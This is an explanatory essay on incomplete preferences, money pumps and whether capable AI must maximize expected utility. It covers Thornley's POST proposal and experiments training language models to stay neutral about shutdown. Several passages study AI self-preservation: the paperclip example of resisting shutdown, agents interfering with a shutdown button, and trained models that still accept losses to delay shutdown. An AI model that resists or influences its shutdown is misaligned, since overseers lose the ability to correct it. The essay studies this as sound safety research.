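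Gustafsson and Thornley argued about this in the comments on Thornley's post in February 2023. Gustafsson objected that the policy gives up Decision-Tree Separability and amounts to the Conservative Approach, which was not new. The two differ slightly, because Thornley's policy does not depend on an adopted plan and would let an agent that had planned to keep the egg take the album at node 3. But Gustafsson's objection applies to both, since both let something unavailable affect the choice. He added that a good memory would not give the agent a reason to rule out A− at node 2.

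Gustafsson also pointed out that an agent can avoid these pumps by having complete preferences, so the wish to avoid them cannot by itself justify the policy. This is correct, but if the policy and Completeness both prevent the loss, the wish to avoid it does not by itself justify Completeness either. He needs his separate defense of Decision-Tree Separability to rule out the policy, as he said in the same exchange.

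Thornley replied that he was disputing the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, not arguing about what rationality requires. To resist that claim, he needs only to say that such agents' dispositions to choose sometimes depend on parts of the tree they can no longer reach. He was willing to grant that an agent has no reason to rule out A− at node 2, as long as an advanced agent might rule it out anyway.

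Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the difference between permission and requirement. Gustafsson holds that keeping the album at node 2 is not irrational, so he cannot criticize an agent for always keeping it there. He also says that the Conservative Approach conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability only if it is a requirement. But if it is merely permitted, taking A− is not irrational either, and that is all he needs at node 2 to derive the rule of caution.

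In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley also defends the view that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time. He discusses a puzzle about an agent who cannot compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari, and concludes that the link between preference and rational permission is subtler than philosophers usually assume. If he is right, knowing that an agent has no preference between the album and A− is not enough to tell us whether it may take A− after turning down the free egg.

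Gustafsson has the better case against a requirement, since nothing the agent can still get at node 2 counts against A−. But an agent can avoid the loss without a requirement. At node 1, it has good reason to want to follow the policy later, because the policy lets it try for the album without risking A−. At node 2, none of its preferences gives it a reason to abandon the policy.

The table shows where each kind of agent can end up in the single-souring pump.

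| Chooser | What the agent does about A− | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | May take it at node 2, having compared it only with B | A, B or A− |
| Naive, with the Maximization Rule | Excludes it at node 1 but may take it at node 2, when A is gone | A, B or A− |
| Precautionary | Keeps the egg at node 1 and so never gets the offer | A |
| Resolute | Excludes it when choosing a plan and then keeps to the plan | A or B |
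| DSM | Excludes it at both nodes, because A was available at node 1 | A or B |

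## Whether capable AI must maximize expected utility

An agent that uses DSM keeps its preferential gaps and still never ends up with the egg and the fee. If AI systems can do the same, a well-known argument about them rests on a false premise. Thornley calls it the coherence argument:

1. An agent that is not representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
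3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

People who make this argument often add that such a system would probably seek power and resist being shut down. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), where he set out to derive expected utility theory "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms".

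John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem most often cited for step 1. An agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. Independence means that a preference between two prospects doesn't change when each is mixed with the same third prospect. Continuity means roughly that a small enough chance of something much better or worse never overturns a preference. The theorem is not about dominated strategies, so step 1 also needs an argument that violating any of the four axioms exposes an agent to them.

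For Completeness, that argument has to come from the single-souring pump and similar pumps. If an agent can refuse A− because it gave up A earlier, it can violate Completeness without pursuing a dominated strategy, and step 1 is false. The other axioms are then in doubt too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume Completeness. Thornley points out that Omohundro overlooked Completeness.

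### What rationality requires and what training produces

Gustafsson could be right that rationality requires Completeness even if capable AI will not satisfy it. Training rewards results. A system that keeps the album at node 2 because it earlier gave up the egg gets a good result, so training does not penalize the habit, even if Decision-Tree Separability implies that the egg is irrelevant.

An AI system could also end up with complete preferences for reasons unrelated to money pumps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally collect the preference data for aligning AI by making people choose between two alternatives, without letting them answer that the two are incomparable. A system that learns from such data might have complete preferences simply because people had no way to report incomplete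 ones.

Thornley grants that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, may get something very close to an expected utility maximizer. He mainly disputes the narrower claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences at the start will later close them because of money pumps.

### Yudkowsky's and Shah's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of the coherence argument, replied to Thornley's post with a money pump. Whenever an agent had a preferential gap between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle of trades, and he expected the agent not to object because it preferred neither. He meant to combine this with the Complete Class Theorem, which does concern dominated strategies. It says that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities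 to the possible circumstances. The theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, and Yudkowsky wanted his money pumps to justify both assumptions.

His swaps work only on an agent that accepts any trade across a gap, whatever it has already turned down. Myopic and naive choosers may both do that, so myopia is not strictly necessary. But an agent with Thornley's policy takes the album and then refuses to swap it for the egg with a fee, while a precautionary agent refuses the first swap.

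An agent with foresight also avoids a pump that another commenter proposed, for an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. In this pump, the agent picks C over A, pays a cent to trade C for B, and pays another cent to trade B for A. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would expect to make both payments, so it would see that it was choosing between A and A minus two cents, and would take A at the start.

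Yudkowsky then asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, does not look like an expected utility maximizer and is not dominated. He compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all options, so it satisfies Completeness. A commenter offered a better example, an agent that follows Thornley's policy and prefers one basket of fruit to another only if it has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas. Such an agent is clearly possible, but it is harder to say whether it could compete with an expected utility maximizer, since it has to remember what it turned down. Another commenter thought that an equally powerful agent with complete preferences would often be simpler to build. That is a reason to expect more agents with complete preferences,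 but it does not defend step 1.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was less interested in whether the theorems exist. He replied that theorems always have antecedents and that the real question is why an AI would have goals. He has also pointed out that if we see only an agent's choices and know nothing about its preferences, we can describe any behavior as maximizing expected utility. Step 3 by itself therefore predicts very little. To conclude that a system will resist shutdown, one also has to assume something about what the system cares about.

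### Acting as if preferences were complete

The most serious reply to Thornley is that his agent avoids the loss, but its preferences may no longer be incomplete in any way that matters. Once the agent has swapped the egg for the album, it always keeps the album when offered A−, so an observer might conclude that it prefers the album to A−. If every refusal settles a few more choices like this, the agent could gradually come to behave like an expected utility maximizer.

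Petersen calls this effect trammelling. According to Thornley, it makes the agent's preferences effectively complete once, for every pair of options with a gap between them, the agent has turned down something it strictly prefers to one of the pair. Turning down the egg settles the choice between the album and A−, because the agent prefers the egg to A−. It does not settle the choice between the album and the egg if someone offers the egg again.

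Suppose the agent is offered only eggs and albums, each with between $0 and $10 in cash, and has a preferential gap between every egg and every album. Turning down an egg with $5 rules out every egg with less. But no number of offers can rule out the egg with $10 or the album with $10, because the agent is never offered a better egg or album to turn down.

Petersen's results are more general. If the agent's decision tree grows without adding new prospects, trammelling never occurs. If new prospects do appear, the number of comparability classes limits how much trammelling can occur. The eggs form one class and the albums another, because the agent can rank the members of each class but can't compare members of different classes. The best options in each class always remain open.

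Gaps still don't leave the agent free at every step. In the single-sweetening pump, an agent using DSM has to trade the plain egg for the album, because that is the way to the egg plus a dollar. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the agent is then reliably choosing one of two incomparable options. If those options were "shutdown button pressed" and "shutdown button not pressed", the agent might interfere with the button to get something later. Petersen replied that the agent may end with either the album or the improved egg, and has no reason to make one more likely than the other. Both are right, but Petersen is talking about where the agent ends up and the commenter about what it does on the way.

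Thornley adds that an agent that always chooses the album over A− need not prefer the album. One could say that an agent prefers a result only if it also takes opportunities to make that result more likely. An agent might keep the album whenever someone offers A− and still do nothing to increase its chances of getting the album rather than A−.

### Why an agent might close its own gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. In their pizza example, John and David are stuck with mushroom because each vetoes one of the two trades that lead to pepperoni. They could agree to give up their vetoes. If both trades are then offered, they get pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom.

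The deal can be worthwhile even if the pepperoni offer may never come. If John values pepperoni at 1, mushroom at 0 and anchovy at −1, he gains on average when the chance of the pepperoni offer is above 1/2. David likes mushroom least, so he gains whether or not that offer comes. Once the deal binds them, they act like a single agent with complete preferences, who ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

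A general mathematical result explains this. Suppose each subagent maximizes expected utility and they can randomize between plans. Then any plan they can't improve for one subagent without making it worse for another maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. An agent that maximizes a fixed weighted sum has complete preferences.

Petersen replies that an agent using DSM has nothing to gain from such a deal. It compares whole plans, so it sees at the start that keeping the mushroom pizza is worse than trading twice, and it gives up the mushroom pizza without any contract. Wentworth and Lorell's argument works against an agent whose subagents veto each trade separately, but it is much weaker against one that already avoids dominated plans. The weighted sum shows that such an agent's plan in any one tree may look like that of an expected utility maximizer, but the agent could act on different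 weights in another tree. A deal with fixed weights would remove that freedom. It would also give the agent a rate at which to trade one kind of outcome for another, which Thornley wants to prevent when one of the outcomes is an early shutdown.

### Agents that will not pay to avoid shutdown

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes that developers train agents to have gaps. A trajectory is a whole course of events up to the agent's shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, a condition called POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). The agent cannot be indifferent between every pair of different-length trajectories. If it were indifferent between a short trajectory and each of two long ones of the same length, transitivity would make it indifferent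 between the two long ones, so it could not prefer the better of them.

Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. This raises the worry that a POST-agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent never believes it fully controls when it will be shut down. An early shutdown might be 1 per cent likely if the agent resists and 99 per cent likely if it doesn't, but short and long trajectories are possible either way. The agent is therefore choosing between lotteries over the same trajectory lengths, and POST allows preferences between such lotteries.

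The next step is that an agent should not give up anything to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference between. If a wheel decides which flavor of ice cream you get, and you don't prefer any flavor to another, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. A POST-agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so it should not give up anything to make a later shutdown more likely.

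Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it makes one fewer paperclip, but shutdown is much more likely to come later.

| Choice | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

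An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A POST-agent compares the two choices at each trajectory length and allows shutdown, because doing so gives it one more paperclip at both lengths. This strategy is not dominated, because the agent does not prefer the long trajectory with two paperclips to the short one with one. The argument applies only if resisting leaves the agent worse off at one or more lengths and better off at none.

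In the latest version of the paper (July 2026), Thornley derives a stronger condition called Neutrality+, under which the agent maximizes expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. In the example, the agent adds up the totals for each length and compares 1 + 3 = 4 with 0 + 2 = 2. This rule gives every such lottery a number, so the agent can rank all the lotteries it is likely to meet in use. The gaps in its preferences are between trajectories of different lengths, and they make it ignore how likely each length is. Trammelling is therefore less of a threat to the proposal than it first seems, because past refusals can only settle choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

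Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train such agents. An agent goes through the same situation 32 times without remembering its earlier choices, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same trajectory length. Suppose there are two lengths and a discount of 0.9, and the agent chose the long trajectory in its first two runs. Its third reward would be multiplied by 0.9 if it chose long again, and by about 1.11 if it chose short. The agent does best by choosing a length at random and then performing as well as possible within it.

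The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on multiple-choice questions about trajectories with known lengths, then gave them 500 questions of a new kind, in which they could accept a loss to influence the time of shutdown. In one, a model drafting a speech would score 6.0 on average if it left the shutdown probabilities alone. It could raise this average to 6.5 by making a late shutdown more likely, but its score would then be one point lower whenever shutdown came.

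Training cut Llama's average probability of accepting a lower score to influence shutdown from 0.42 to 0.23, and Qwen's from 0.62 to 0.30, which is still far from zero. Before training, this was the most likely answer on more than half of the questions for both models; afterwards, it was the most likely on fewer than 1 per cent. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so didn't lower its score at any length, or even improved it at each one, so it had partly learned a cruder rule than the intended one.

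The speech example also shows a drawback of the proposal, since the user gets an average score of 6.0 when 6.5 was available. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this kind of loss has no upper limit. Suppose an agent can press a button to keep running and collect coins in the extra time. An agent trained in this way presses the button only half the time, however valuable the coins become. Thorstad also doubts that the loss is necessary, since an agent that cares about human preferences could take a shutdown request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful.

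The user bears the loss Thorstad describes. The agent loses nothing by its own preferences, so no money pump gives it a reason to change them. But developers who want higher scores would have a reason to train away the gaps in its preferences, even if the coherence argument is unsound.

### Looking for gaps in language models

Many tests of language models' preferences cannot detect a preferential gap, because they force the model to choose. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) made open-weight models choose between every pair of items in sets that included jokes, city populations and moral dilemmas. Several underlying rankings still predicted the choices better than one did, a result that resembles Rabinowicz's model of an agent undecided between complete rankings.

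*Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 language models two further options, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked to state their preferences, the models chose one of these two in 48.2 to 100 per cent of answers, depending on the model, so forced choices had hidden many cases in which a model would not state a preference for either option. But the study counts both answers as neutral, and neither reliably separates a preferential gap from indifference. A model may answer "Depends" because the question leaves out something it needs to know. Models are also poor at recognizing incomparability. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they almost never answered "can't decide" about another agent's preferences, even when the list they had been given left the comparison open.

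A better test would sweeten one of the options. Thornley describes one in which an agent first chooses A over B, then agrees to trade A for B, which shows that it has no strict preference between them. The tester then offers A plus a dollar in exchange for B. An indifferent agent that likes money would accept, so a refusal shows a gap in the agent's preferences.

Cullen and colleagues' first experiment with a language model comes close to this. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and then asked it 1,000 questions in which it could collect a more valuable coin only by delaying shutdown. The difference in value ranged from 1 to 25. The model delayed shutdown 436 times, and whenever it delayed, it took the more valuable coin. On the typical question, its odds of delaying were close to even. If it had been indifferent between an early shutdown and a late one with a slightly better coin, it should have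 preferred the late one when the coin was much better. On Thornley's behavioral definition, the model had a preferential gap.
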